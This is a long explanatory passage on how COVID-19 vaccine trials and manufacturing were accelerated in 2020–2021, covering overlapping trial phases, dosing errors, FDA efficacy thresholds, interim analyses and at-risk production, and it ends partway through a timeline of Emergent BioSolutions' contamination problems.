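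Moderna's Phase 3 trial started on 27 July, the same day as Pfizer's. In NIH's *Phase 3 clinical trial of investigational vaccine for COVID-19 begins* (2020), Anthony Fauci, whose institute had developed the vaccine with Moderna, justified the start by citing early evidence that the vaccine was safe and produced an immune response. The last of the younger Phase 2 volunteers had been due their second injection around 9 July, so complete results from one month after that injection could not yet have existed.

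| | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 began | 29 April 2020 | 16 March 2020 |
| Phase 2 began | 27 July, as the first 360 people in Phase 2/3 | About 29 May |
| Phase 3 began | 27 July | 27 July |
| Known by then | Side effects and antibodies up to 14 days after the second dose, for two vaccines at several doses | Side effects and antibodies in 45 younger adults at three doses |
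| Not yet known | All Phase 2 results; whether the vaccine prevented disease | Complete Phase 2 comparison of 50 and 100 µg; whether the vaccine prevented disease |

Overlapping the phases can reduce the supply of a vaccine even when the efficacy trial succeeds, because the company may choose a larger dose than necessary. Waiting for Phase 2 would probably not have changed Moderna's decision to run a large trial, but it might have changed the dose. The company expected to make between 500 million and one billion doses a year at 100 µg. If 50 µg had worked as well, the same quantity of mRNA would have vaccinated up to twice as many people. One company, which GAO does not name, said the emergency left it no time to find the lowest effective dose. It chose a dose that volunteers tolerated and that was most likely to work, and accepted that it might be using more vaccine than necessary.

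### The stage that nobody skipped

GAO found that every company to reach Phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before completing Phase 1. Completing a phase includes long-term follow-up, so this overlap was less reckless than it sounds. Pfizer planned to follow some Phase 1 volunteers for two years after their second dose, so waiting for Phase 1 to finish would have delayed the large trial until 2022.

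All six companies collected early safety and antibody data from a small number of people before starting large trials, as they would have done without a pandemic. This stage was the one most worth waiting for because it was short, exposed few people to an untested product, and often changed what the company did next, as Pfizer's many revisions show. The companies left until later the data that took longer to collect and was less likely to change their plans.

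### Two dosing errors

Two other candidates had dosing problems, which makes them a harder test of overlapping phases than the successful mRNA trials. On 11 December 2020, Sanofi (2020) announced that the protein vaccine it was developing with GSK had produced too weak an immune response in older adults, although adults aged 18 to 49 had responded about as strongly as people who had recovered from COVID-19. These results came from a combined Phase 1/2 trial of about 440 people that had begun in September.

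The companies had given volunteers less of the spike protein than they intended. They grew the protein in insect cells and measured it with an antibody that was supposed to recognise only the spike. *Translatability scoring in prospective and retrospective COVID drug development cases* explains that this antibody also detected protein from the cells, so the companies overestimated how much spike protein the vaccine contained.

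Overlapping the phases did not cause this error, since the same faulty measurement would have misled a company that ran Phase 1 and Phase 2 in sequence. Haste may have contributed if the companies spent less time than usual checking the test, but there is no direct evidence that they did. The combined trial exposed the problem within about three months, but a smaller Phase 1 trial might have revealed the weak response after fewer people had received the faulty formulation.

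Experience with similar products had not prevented the mistake. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines strategies* notes that Sanofi already made an influenza vaccine in insect cells and that GSK had used the same adjuvant in a pandemic influenza vaccine. That experience was good evidence about the method's safety, but it gave no information about how much spike protein the new vaccine contained.

Sanofi and GSK began a new Phase 2 trial in February 2021 rather than take the weak formulation into Phase 3. The trial tested doses of 5, 10 and 15 µg in 722 adults. *A Comprehensive Review of the Protein Subunit Vaccines Against COVID-19* reports that between 95% and 100% of participants, depending on the group, developed antibodies. However, repeating Phase 2 delayed the vaccine's expected availability from the middle of 2021 to late in the year, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Sanofi, GSK announced vaccine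 trial delay*.

AstraZeneca's error occurred in a British trial run by its partner, the University of Oxford, outside Warp Speed. Oxford's researchers measured the strength of a new batch by how much light it absorbed. An emulsifier in the batch distorted the reading, so they thought the vaccine was about twice as strong as it was, and some volunteers received only half the intended first dose. The researchers noticed that side effects were milder than expected. They kept the half-dose volunteers in the trial as a separate group, with the British regulator's agreement.

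In November 2020 AstraZeneca and Oxford announced that their vaccine was 90% effective among 2,741 people in the group assigned a half dose followed by a full dose, compared with 62% among 8,895 people in the groups assigned two full doses. The smaller first dose may not have caused the difference. The 90% figure was based on only 33 Covid-19 cases. Nobody in the half-dose group was over 55, and most had waited longer between injections than people in the other groups. The researchers had not planned the comparison, so they could not separate the effect of the dose from these other differences. AstraZeneca's large American trial, which Warp Speed funded, later found 76% efficacy with two full doses.

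Overlap probably made the consequences of the distorted light reading worse, though it did not cause the distortion. The British efficacy trial had started in late May, five weeks after the vaccine was first given to a human, while the researchers were still bringing in batches from new manufacturers. The mistake therefore affected people whose illnesses would count towards the efficacy result. In a separate dose-finding trial, the same mistake would have been easier to correct and would have left the main result clear.

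### When overlap is safe

Starting Phase 3 before Phase 2 ends usually risks money and volunteers more than time. If the dose is wrong and Phase 2 reveals it, the company finds out on the same date whether or not Phase 3 has started, and can begin correcting the dose then. The overlap will have wasted part of a Phase 3 trial, but it delays the company only if the abandoned trial has used up staff, clinics or volunteers that the corrected one needs.

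In a pandemic, the extra cost of overlapping phases is small compared with the value of the time saved. In the earlier hypothetical example, a company that committed to Phase 3 before seeing the Phase 2 result spent an extra $100 million on average. Saving a month might be worth $25 billion to the United States. Even if Phase 2 has a 50% chance of overturning the plan, and only one vaccine in five works when the plan is right, the expected gain from saving one month is 0.5 × 0.2 × $25 billion = $2.5 billion. The gain would be smaller if another vaccine was about to succeed anyway, but it would have to be much smaller to fall below the extra $100 million.

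This calculation leaves out harm to volunteers and damage to the evidence, so a favourable result alone does not justify overlap. The company still has to test the actual product in a small group early on, while it can change its plans. Sanofi's experience shows why data from similar vaccines cannot replace this test. The company also has to be able to stop the later stage quickly, which requires someone with access to the unblinded data and a rule written in advance, like Pfizer's rule for severe cases.

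Finally, the missing information should be unlikely to change the decision to proceed. Pfizer could reasonably start its large trial without antibody results from another 360 people, because it already had encouraging results at the same dose. By December 2020, Sanofi and GSK's early trial had cast doubt on their dose, so they were right to repeat Phase 2 before enrolling thousands of people.

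## Interim analyses planned in advance and the efficacy threshold

The companies started their large trials sooner by overlapping the early phases. The length of those trials then depended mostly on how quickly volunteers fell ill with COVID-19. The trials were event-driven, meaning that statisticians would analyse the results once a set number of volunteers had fallen ill. Moderna planned its main analysis for 151 cases and Pfizer for 164. Both companies also scheduled interim analyses at smaller numbers of cases, so that a very effective vaccine could pass early.

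A company can shorten an event-driven trial by enrolling more people. In the talk *SARS-COV-2 Vaccine Trials*, Viele (2021), a statistician who designs clinical trials, estimated that about 1.25% of Americans would become recorded cases in 100 days at October 2020 rates. That comes to about 188 cases among 15,000 people on placebo. Twice as many volunteers would produce the same number of cases in half the time. The evidence of efficacy would be just as strong, but the investigators would have followed each volunteer for less time.

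### The FDA's threshold

*Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*, guidance the FDA issued in June 2020, set two conditions for efficacy. The trial's estimate had to be at least 50%, and the lower end of its confidence interval had to be above 30%. A confidence interval is a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, and it narrows as cases accumulate. The FDA wanted companies to widen the interval to account for repeated analyses of the data, and it applied the same conditions to interim and final results.

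The second condition makes it less likely that a weak vaccine passes by luck. If 20 people fall ill in the vaccine group and 40 in a placebo group of the same size, the estimated efficacy is 50%. But a vaccine with a true efficacy of 30% would produce a result at least that good about one time in seven.

In practice, the second condition was harder to meet. Under Pfizer's protocol, a vaccine needed an estimated efficacy of at least 52.3% to pass at the final analysis of 164 cases. A vaccine with a true efficacy of 50% had only a 44% chance of passing at any point in the trial. The chance rose to 87% for a true efficacy of 60%, and to more than 99.9% for 70%.

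Requiring only that a vaccine do some good would have been risky. Lin, Zeng and colleagues warn in *Evaluating the Efficacy of COVID-19 Vaccines* that an ineffective vaccine could make the pandemic worse, because people who trusted it might give up other precautions. A World Health Organization advisory panel had also recommended a 50% minimum. The FDA later dropped the fixed figure and asked companies to justify their own, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*.

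### Why extra looks need a stricter test

Suppose a vaccine's true efficacy is exactly 30%, so it ought to fail, and statisticians use a test that would wrongly pass it 2.5% of the time. If they apply that test at three evenly spaced looks and stop at the first success, the chance of a false positive rises to about 5%. With five looks it is about 7%. Random variation in who gets sick makes the vaccine appear more effective at some points in the trial than at others, and each look is another chance to test it when it appears better than it is.

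The solution is to treat the 2.5% as a budget and decide in advance how much of it each look may use. Moderna used a standard formula called a spending function. When a trial has collected a fraction t of its planned cases, the total chance of a false positive so far may be no more than

2[1 − Φ(2.24/√t)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This gives 0.015% at 53 cases, 0.74% at 106 and the full 2.5% at 151. The formula allows very little at first because early results swing widely.

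According to the FDA's (2020) briefing document on Moderna's vaccine, a result passed at the first look only if a vaccine with 30% efficacy would produce one that good no more than 0.02% of the time. The limit was 0.73% at the second look and 2.27% at the last. These figures add up to slightly more than 2.5%, but the overall chance of a false positive is still 2.5%, because a vaccine that passed by chance at one look would often have passed at another as well. BioPharma Dive reports that Moderna's vaccine needed an estimated efficacy of about 74% to pass at 53 cases and 57% at 106.

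Interim looks therefore carry only a small statistical penalty. Moderna's final test was only slightly stricter than the 2.5% it could have used without them. The spending function also lets statisticians look earlier or later than planned, as long as the results do not influence the timing. Moderna's first look came at 95 cases instead of the planned 53, and the FDA reports a limit of 0.47% for that look, which matches the formula.

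Fixed rules offer little protection if the company can watch the results and change its plans. Moderna did not know which of its sick volunteers had received the vaccine. The trial's data and safety monitoring board, which did know, reported to a group with members from Moderna and two government agencies. NIAID's *Promising Interim Results from Clinical Trial of NIH-Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) notes that the same board oversaw the other Phase 3 trials that Warp Speed supported. A shared board could notice a safety problem appearing in several trials and judge the trials consistently, but a mistake in its judgment could affect all of them. Pfizer, which ran its trial without federal money, had its own board.

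### Four companies' plans

Viele compared the plans in four companies' published protocols. Each plan capped the total chance of wrongly passing a vaccine with 30% efficacy at 2.5%, but the companies divided that chance differently across their analyses.

| Company | Planned volunteers | Planned looks |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna | 30,000 | 53, 106 and 151 cases |
| Pfizer | 44,000 | 32, 62, 92, 120 and 164 cases |
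| AstraZeneca | 30,000 | 75 and 150 cases |
| Johnson & Johnson | 60,000 | Every week once certain conditions were met |

Johnson & Johnson set both safety and efficacy conditions for its first interim analysis. Half the volunteers had to have two months of follow-up, and the trial had to have at least 20 cases, including five severe ones and six in people aged 60 or over.

Pfizer used much more of its trial's allowed false-positive risk at early analyses than Moderna did. The next table shows the maximum number of cases among vaccinated people at each analysis for Pfizer's vaccine to pass. The last two columns give the chance that the vaccine passes at that analysis after not passing at any earlier one.

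| Total cases | Most allowed among the vaccinated | Estimated efficacy at that limit | Chance of passing if true efficacy is 30% | Chance of passing if true efficacy is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 76.9% | 0.6% | 72.2% |
| 62 | 15 | 68.1% | 0.3% | 23.8% |
| 92 | 25 | 62.7% | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| 120 | 35 | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 164 | 53 | 52.3% | 0.7% | Less than 0.1% |

At its first interim analysis, planned for 32 cases, Pfizer accepted a 0.6% chance of a false positive, about 40 times what Moderna accepted at 53 cases. This gave a vaccine with 80% efficacy almost a three-in-four chance of passing at that first analysis. Across all the analyses, the chance of wrongly passing a vaccine with 30% efficacy was still 2.1%.

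Pfizer also planned to use the first three interim analyses to identify a failing vaccine. If the chance of eventual success fell below 5%, the protocol called for the company to stop the trial, although it could choose to continue. A vaccine with 30% efficacy had a 79% chance of meeting this condition at one of the three analyses, compared with 5% for a vaccine with 60% efficacy. Stopping early would have freed volunteers and clinics for other candidates.

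### Pfizer's look at 94 cases

On 9 November, Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) announced the results of their first interim analysis. *Pfizer announces initial Phase 3 data* (Salzman, Whitcraft and Strauss, 2020) reported that the analysis covered 94 cases and showed efficacy above 90%.

To see how strong this result was, start with the share of cases that should occur among vaccinated people. Suppose the two groups are the same size and a person on placebo has a risk p of falling ill. A vaccinated person's risk is then p(1 − VE), where VE is vaccine efficacy. The vaccinated group's expected share of all cases, which Pfizer's statisticians called θ, is

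θ = p(1 − VE) / [p(1 − VE) + p] = (1 − VE)/(2 − VE).

The risk p cancels out, so the calculation works whether the virus is spreading quickly or slowly. A useless vaccine gives θ = 0.5. At 30% efficacy, θ = 0.7/1.7 = 0.41, so about 39 of the 94 cases should be among vaccinated people. An efficacy above 90% means at most eight were. If the true efficacy were 30%, the chance of eight or fewer would be less than two in a trillion. Pfizer's vaccine could have passed with about three times as many cases among vaccinated people.

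Pfizer wrote its rule in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, called a prior, and updates it as data arrive. Pfizer's prior for θ was a beta distribution with parameters 0.700102 and 1, whose mean of 0.41 corresponds to an efficacy of 30%. The prior was very vague, with a 95% range that ran from a vaccine that multiplied the risk of illness by 27 to one that prevented 99.5% of cases.

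To update this prior, statisticians add the number of cases among vaccinated people to the first parameter and the number among people on placebo to the second. The prior therefore has about as much influence as two extra cases. With eight cases among the vaccinated and 86 on placebo, the parameters become 8.7 and 87, and the mean of θ falls to 0.09. The vaccine passed an interim analysis if the updated distribution gave a probability above 99.5% that efficacy exceeded 30%. The final analysis required a probability above 98.6%.

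Pfizer's statisticians chose those thresholds to keep the total false-positive rate within 2.5%, so the Bayesian rule was about as demanding as the conventional rules in the other trials. Its main advantage is that the result is easier to interpret. In *Lessons Learned from the Bayesian Design and Analysis*, Ji and Yuan (2021) reconstructed the model and used the final data to calculate a 98% probability that efficacy was above 90%. They criticised the published trial report for leaving such statements out of its main results and for mislabelling some Bayesian intervals as confidence intervals, but these mistakes did not change the conclusion.

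### Final results and the time saved

The final results confirmed the interim results. Pfizer counted illnesses that began at least seven days after the second dose, and Moderna counted those that began at least 14 days after.

| | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| First look | 94 cases; efficacy above 90% | 95 cases: 5 vaccinated, 90 placebo; efficacy 94.5% |
| Final analysis | 170 cases: 8 vaccinated, 162 placebo | 196 cases: 11 vaccinated, 185 placebo |
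| Final efficacy (95% interval) | 95.0% (90.3% to 97.6%) | 94.1% (89.3% to 96.8%) |
| Severe cases | 1 vaccinated, 9 placebo | 0 vaccinated, 30 placebo |

Both lower limits were about three times the FDA's 30%.

The interim analyses saved less time than their planners might have hoped, because infections surged that autumn. Moderna had expected to reach its first analysis in late November, but it had 95 cases by 7 November and 196 by 21 November, so only two weeks separated the data for its interim and final analyses. Pfizer announced its first result nine days before its final one. Moderna still used its interim result to apply for authorization on 30 November, a week before it sent the FDA the final analysis, so reviewers could start sooner. In a slower epidemic, going from 53 to 151 cases might have taken months.

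### Criticism in the autumn of 2020

Several experts objected that Pfizer planned to look too early. Other companies planned their first look at around 50 cases, compared with Pfizer's 32, according to reporting published by the Pulitzer Center. Viele replied that a split of six cases among the vaccinated and 26 on placebo is better evidence of efficacy than the split of 53 and 111 that would pass at the final analysis. However, the early estimate is less precise. It shows convincingly that efficacy is above 30%, but not whether it is nearer 60% or 90%, which matters to governments choosing between vaccines.

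Stopping early also leaves less information about particular groups. Even in Moderna's final analysis, the efficacy estimate for people aged 65 or over was 86.4%, with an interval from 61.4% to 95.5%. Stopping at 32 cases would have left almost nothing to report about older people, who were at the greatest risk.

Pfizer dropped the planned 32-case analysis after discussions with the FDA and planned to wait for at least 62 cases. Fortune (2020) reported that Pfizer stopped testing volunteers' samples for the virus during those discussions. By the time it restarted, the trial had 94 cases. Changing the plan mid-trial would be a serious problem if the company knew how well the vaccine was working, but Pfizer was still blinded and agreed the changes with the FDA before the analysis. Dropping an analysis also left fewer chances for a false positive.

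Another criticism concerned what the trials counted as a case. In slides for the FDA's advisory committee, Doshi (2020), a researcher at the University of Maryland, pointed to a definition that required only a positive test and one symptom, such as a cough or a sore throat. A vaccine could in principle prevent many such cases without preventing deaths. Doshi also noted that Pfizer announced ten severe cases but listed no hospital admissions, intensive care or deaths.

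The companies counted mild cases as well as severe ones because severe illness is much rarer. Lin and colleagues simulated a trial of a vaccine with 60% efficacy in 27,000 people. In six months, about 113 participants developed COVID-19, but only 23 had severe cases. The trial had an 80% chance of success if it counted all symptomatic cases. If it counted only severe cases, the chance was 69%, even for a vaccine that prevented 80% of them. To collect as many severe cases as symptomatic ones, a company would need about five times as many volunteers or five times as long. Lin and colleagues proposed testing both outcomes together, with a suitable adjustment, so that a vaccine could succeed on either.

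Moderna's results largely answered the question about severe disease. All 30 severe cases were in the placebo group, and a vaccine with 30% efficacy against severe disease would produce that split about once in eight million trials. Pfizer's evidence was much weaker, with one severe case in the vaccine group and nine in the placebo group. The same vaccine would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Doshi's point about detail still matters, because the FDA's definition of a severe case included people with low blood oxygen who never entered intensive care. Neither trial was designed mainly to measure whether the vaccine prevented infection without symptoms. Benkeser notes in *At warp speed* that Warp Speed had told companies not to use infection alone as their main outcome.

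### Political pressure and the two-month rule

Critics feared that President Trump's administration would push the FDA to authorize a vaccine before 3 November 2020, when he was up for re-election. In September, news outlets reported that the agency was considering a requirement for two months of follow-up. Reports then emerged that the White House had blocked the stricter guidance, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). On 6 October, the FDA disclosed some of its advice in documents for an advisory committee meeting and published the full guidance hours later. GBH's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020) reported that two administration officials denied that anyone had blocked the guidance.

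In *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), the FDA asked companies for a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, and for at least one month of follow-up on well over 3,000 vaccinated people. Five severe cases in the placebo group would generally be enough to check whether the vaccine made the disease worse. The FDA wanted the two-month median for safety reasons, and also because it considered two months the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection would last.

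These requirements effectively ruled out authorization before the election. Half of the volunteers had to reach two months after their second dose. Pfizer's first Phase 3 volunteers joined on 27 July and were due their second dose three weeks later, so even they could not reach that point until 17 October. Moderna's doses were four weeks apart, so its earliest date was a week later.

Moderna met the two-month requirement only after applying. Its application of 30 November had a median of seven weeks of follow-up, and on 7 December it sent further data with a median of nine weeks. FDA reviewers checked the later data less thoroughly, but they verified the key safety findings, including deaths and other serious events, and found that the two sets of results agreed. The less thorough check was a small concession, in addition to the larger one of accepting two months of follow-up instead of the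 usual six.

After the election, Trump alleged that Pfizer had delayed its announcement for political reasons. Pfizer told FactCheck.org that it hoped a result based on 94 cases would inspire more public trust than one based on 32 (*Trump Baselessly Alleges COVID-19 Vaccine Announcement Was Delayed*, 2020). The allegation returned in 2025. Fierce Pharma's *House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data* reports that GSK had told federal prosecutors that Philip Dormitzer, a vaccine scientist who had moved there from Pfizer, had told colleagues about a deliberate delay. Dormitzer denied this to Reuters, saying that he and his colleagues had sought authorization as early as possible. In June 2025 the House Judiciary Committee (2025) subpoenaed him.

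Dropping the first look and pausing the tests almost certainly postponed the announcement, because a vaccine with 95% efficacy would have had about a 99.9% chance of passing at 32 cases. But the delay does not show that Pfizer acted for political reasons, and the evidence for that motive is a second-hand account that its supposed source disputes. The later announcement also may not have delayed authorization, since on 9 November Pfizer still lacked the safety data the FDA required.

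### Losing the placebo group

Early success made it hard to continue the trials as planned. Moderna intended to follow its volunteers for about 25 months, and Pfizer for two years after the second dose. Once the FDA had authorized the vaccines, people on placebo had good reason to want one. In Moderna's trial, 185 of them had already caught COVID-19, and 30 had been severely ill. Keeping the placebo group unvaccinated through the winter would have led to many more preventable illnesses.

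The FDA did not consider authorization in itself a reason to end blinded follow-up. It suggested that companies could give the vaccine to the placebo group and placebo injections to the vaccinated group, without telling volunteers which they had received first. This crossover would have given everyone the vaccine while letting researchers compare people vaccinated early with people vaccinated later. But both companies told volunteers which group they were in and began offering the vaccine to placebo recipients within weeks of authorization.

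Researchers therefore lost the best way to measure how long protection lasted and whether harms appeared after many months. They could still compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated members of the public, but these groups differ in age, health and behaviour. Comparing the trial's original groups also became less reliable, because people who know they are vaccinated may take more risks.

The vaccines' high efficacy also made it harder to find a way to shorten later trials. If researchers knew what level of antibodies protected people, a company could win approval by showing that its vaccine produced that level, without waiting for thousands of volunteers to be exposed to the virus. Researchers find that level by comparing vaccinated people who fall ill with those who do not. Benkeser points out that only 11 vaccinated people fell ill in Moderna's trial, too few for many such analyses.

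The first successful vaccines made it much slower and more expensive to test later ones directly against disease if trials could no longer use a placebo. The FDA's June guidance allowed a company to compare its vaccine with one already shown to work, but the results had to rule out a risk of illness more than 10% higher than with the proven vaccine. By a rough calculation, a trial comparing two equally good vaccines would need about 1,700 cases in total to have an even chance of meeting this standard. If both had 95% efficacy, cases would also arrive about ten times more slowly than in a trial with a placebo group.

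### Authorization before Phase 3 results

Russia and China put vaccines into use sooner by accepting less evidence. Russia registered Sputnik V on 11 August 2020, four months before the first American authorization, after its developers had tested it in just 76 people. China approved a vaccine from CanSino for military use in June and began giving other experimental vaccines to selected workers in July. Neither country had Phase 3 results when it made these decisions.

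Small trials can show that a vaccine produces antibodies and causes no common, serious side effects. But in the summer of 2020 nobody knew what level of antibodies would protect people, so these trials could not establish efficacy. In Ahuja and colleagues' model, even a viral-vector vaccine already in Phase 3, such as Sputnik V, had only about a 29% chance of success, counting the risk of manufacturing failure.

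Benkeser lists an efficacy of about 92% for Sputnik V in its early Phase 3 results that November, based on 20 cases, with four among vaccinated people and 16 among those on placebo. The efficacy is higher than a direct comparison of those counts would give because the trial had three vaccinated people for every one on placebo. The result was encouraging, but it came three months after registration and could not have informed the decision to register the vaccine.

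In its June guidance, the FDA warned that an emergency authorization before the large trials had finished could reduce the chance of ever showing whether the vaccine worked. Volunteers have less reason to accept a possible placebo when they can get the vaccine elsewhere. In the United States, this problem arose only after both trials had measured efficacy.

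## Manufacturing before the trial results are known

When the FDA authorized the first two vaccines in December 2020, their makers already had millions of doses in stock because they had built factory capacity while the trials were still running. If the trials had failed, the makers would have had to destroy the doses.

Building a factory before approval saves either the time left until approval or the time needed to prepare the factory, whichever is shorter. If approval is three months away and the factory takes six months to prepare, a company that starts building now can supply the public in six months, instead of the nine it would take if it waited for approval. Companies normally wait, and Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues estimate in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* that this leaves at least six months between approval and large-scale vaccination.

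### Why companies wait

If a vaccine fails, its maker may have little other use for the factory. The company also gains little by finishing production sooner. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that has agreed to vaccinate a billion people at $40 each. It earns $40 billion whether it finishes in a month or a year, but finishing in a month takes 12 times as much factory capacity. Companies normally hurry because a rival might take their customers, but that threat is weak when all the companies together cannot meet demand.

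The public gains far more from early doses than the company does, because political and social pressure keeps vaccine prices low in a pandemic. Suppose a vaccine has a 30% chance of success, and the capacity to make one course (the one or two doses a person needs) a year costs $10, as Ahuja and colleagues assumed in their main calculation. Building early wastes the $10 in the 70% of cases where the vaccine fails, an average loss of $7. The company charges the same price whether it builds early or waits.

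Athey and colleagues estimate that having that capacity three months sooner would bring a worldwide benefit of about $1,000 per course. The public's expected gain is therefore $300, compared with an expected loss of $7. Even for a vaccine with a 1% chance of success, the expected gain would roughly equal the expected loss. The real gain is smaller when other vaccines are likely to succeed, because each additional course is worth less than the one before.

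### What early production puts at risk

Manufacturing doses before the trial results are known does not change the trial or the threshold the FDA applies to its results. Unlike overlapping the trial phases, it exposes no extra volunteers to risk, and it does not reduce safety follow-up. This makes it the programme's clearest example of trading resources for time.

A large stockpile could tempt officials to approve a doubtful vaccine. The FDA seems to have resisted any such pressure in AstraZeneca's case, because it never authorized the company's vaccine even though the government had ordered 300 million doses.

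The trial results are useful only if the factory makes the same vaccine that the volunteers received. Large-scale production can alter a vaccine or contaminate it, so companies have to test each step of the process and regulators approve each factory separately.

### How the programme built capacity

Vaccine production has two main stages. One plant makes the active ingredient (drug substance) in bulk, and another usually puts the finished vaccine into vials. The companies found this capacity in different ways, as Bown (2022) describes in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*. Moderna had never sold a product and had no commercial factory, so it hired one contractor to make drug substance in New Hampshire and another to fill vials in Indiana. Pfizer used its own plants in Missouri, Massachusetts and Michigan, and freed space in them by paying contractors to make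 some of its existing medicines. It announced this $150 million plan in May 2020, two months before it had a federal contract, and bore the risk itself.

For most of the other companies, the government paid for capacity directly, under contracts covered in the next section. By January 2021, five of the six companies had begun large-scale production, according to GAO.

Officials could not secure scarce materials with money alone, so they also used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. It allows federal agencies to give a contract a priority rating, which requires the company to fill that order before unrated ones. The company passes the rating on to its suppliers, and they pass it on to theirs. A supplier that refuses can face fines or jail, and it may not charge more for a rated order. The law protects it from being sued if filling a rated order forces it to break another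 customer's contract. By December 2020, officials had given ratings to 18 supply contracts for the vaccine companies.

Giving vaccines priority delayed other products. The Indiana contractor, Catalent, had to break an agreement to fill vials of Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease. Nobody has counted the other contracts that companies broke for the same reason. Pfizer refused a rated contract in July 2020. Later that year it ran short of materials, perhaps because its competitors had priority, and asked for help. The government gave it a rating on 22 December.

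The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the construction of two more production suites at one factory. It also managed seven agreements to expand capacity, including at makers of glass vials and of the nutrient liquid in which cells grow. The State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians who could install and test equipment. Perna sent military planes to collect machinery from Europe that would have taken weeks to arrive by sea. The Department of Defense lent 16 people to work in quality control at two factories until the operators could hire their own staff.

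### What the earlier capacity was worth

In estimates published in February 2021, Ahuja and colleagues projected when the United States and the world would have vaccinated 70% of their populations under three scenarios. Capacity is in courses per year and includes only vaccines that at least one country had approved.

| Scenario | US capacity | US reaches 70% | World capacity | World reaches 70% |
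|---|---|---|---|---|
| No at-risk investment | 0.45 billion, three months late | October 2021 | 3.75 billion, three months late | September 2022 |
| Actual investment | 0.45 billion | July 2021 | 3.75 billion | June 2022 |
| Recommended investment | 1.05 billion | March 2021 | 7.12 billion | October 2021 |

The actual at-risk investment produced estimated benefits of $390 billion for the United States and $1.6 trillion for the world. The recommended investment would have added an estimated $167 billion for the United States and $1.14 trillion for the world.

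The gap between July and October is three months because the model assumes that deliveries start on 1 January 2021 with at-risk investment and on 1 April without it. The economists call three months a very ambitious time for building capacity after approval, so they may have understated the benefit of at-risk investment. A delay of six months, the minimum that Castillo and colleagues consider normal, would move the October date to January 2022.

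The July date was too optimistic because the economists counted AstraZeneca's vaccine in the American supply, where it made up a third of the 37.5 million courses a month in their scenario. Without it, the same calculation gives October, and the date without at-risk investment also becomes later. By the end of June 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had supplied just over 360 million doses, enough for 180 million people, compared with 225 million courses in the scenario. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine filled part of the gap.

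The March date is even more doubtful. It would have required factories that could make almost 90 million courses a month by New Year's Day, based on a model that the economists ran the previous August. It also depends on people accepting vaccines as fast as factories could make them. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that the recommended spending may have been too high, partly because the model left out the economic damage from the taxes needed to pay for it.

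Castillo and colleagues assumed that the world could make 3 billion courses a year, with half of this capacity ready in January 2021 and the rest in April. They estimated that all this capacity would prevent $17.4 trillion of harm over two years, or about $5,800 per course of annual capacity, while companies were charging between $6 and $40 a course.

That estimate depends on the assumed harm from the pandemic, which Castillo and colleagues put at $1 trillion a month. They doubled the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output to allow for damage to health and education. If they had counted only lost output, the value would have been $2,900 per course. The $5,800 is also an average, and the first courses are worth the most because they go to the people at greatest risk. An extra billion courses of annual capacity would have been worth $989 each if ready in April 2021, and $576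 if ready in July.

Most of the $5,800 is the value of having vaccine factories at all, including those that companies would have built after approval. The $1,000 from Athey and colleagues is a better measure of what at-risk investment achieved. It comes from a similar model in which building the same capacity three months earlier prevents $3 trillion of harm. That total is just three months multiplied by $1 trillion a month, so the exact $1,000 figure is not very reliable. But even if it were 25 times too high, the true value would still equal the highest price that companies received.

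### Shortages and Novavax's delays

Factories competed for the same materials. Representatives of one plant told GAO that it was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that had typically shipped within a week before the pandemic. The plant had trouble obtaining chemicals and the disposable plastic bags that line the tanks where cells grow. In May 2021 an executive at ABEC, which makes such bags, said that many customers reported waiting 10 to 12 months for them. Industry groups told GAO that too few plants could fill vials.

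Like vaccine companies, suppliers had reason to avoid building too much capacity, since demand would fall when the pandemic ended. Bown argues that the Defense Production Act may have made the shortages worse, because suppliers could not charge more for rated orders and so had less incentive to expand. The government paid some suppliers to expand, including $32 million to Cytiva, a major supplier of equipment and materials, but Bown considers this too little. Pfizer later said that earlier investment in its supply chain could have increased capacity sooner.

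American factories had an early lead in vaccine production, but the European Union overtook their total output in May 2021 and India did so in June. By the end of the year, European plants had made more than 2.5 billion doses and American plants about 1 billion. Warp Speed had paid for enough capacity to vaccinate Americans, and Pfizer and Moderna had little commercial reason to build American factories to supply the rest of the world, because those factories might soon stand idle.

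In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Novavax $1.6 billion to demonstrate large-scale production of its vaccine and supply 100 million doses. In September officials gave the contract a priority rating for raw materials and spare parts. The FDA did not authorize the vaccine until two years after the award.

Novavax relied on contractors in several countries. Its chief executive was among those who complained in 2021 that foreign factories could not get materials because American ones had priority. The rating system did put American orders first, but Bown says that some politicians and executives were wrong to accuse the United States of banning exports. The government removed the ratings for Novavax, AstraZeneca and Sanofi in June 2021. Shortages probably contributed to Novavax's delay, but it is unclear how much of the two years they explain.

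### Contamination at Emergent BioSolutions

The programme's largest manufacturing failure occurred at Emergent BioSolutions' Bayview plant in Baltimore. BARDA had partnered with the company in 2012 to keep factory capacity in reserve for emergencies. Officials recommended the plant to Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, and Emergent made drug substance for both. The main account is *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Democratic majority staff wrote it and it criticises the Trump administration, but they relied on internal emails, and the dose counts come from the two vaccine companies.

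| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | BARDA and the FDA both find serious faults at the plant, including untrained staff and poor safeguards against contamination |
| 24 May 2020 | The government awards Emergent a $628 million contract |
| 11 June 2020 | The FDA tells Emergent that it is not ready for commercial production |
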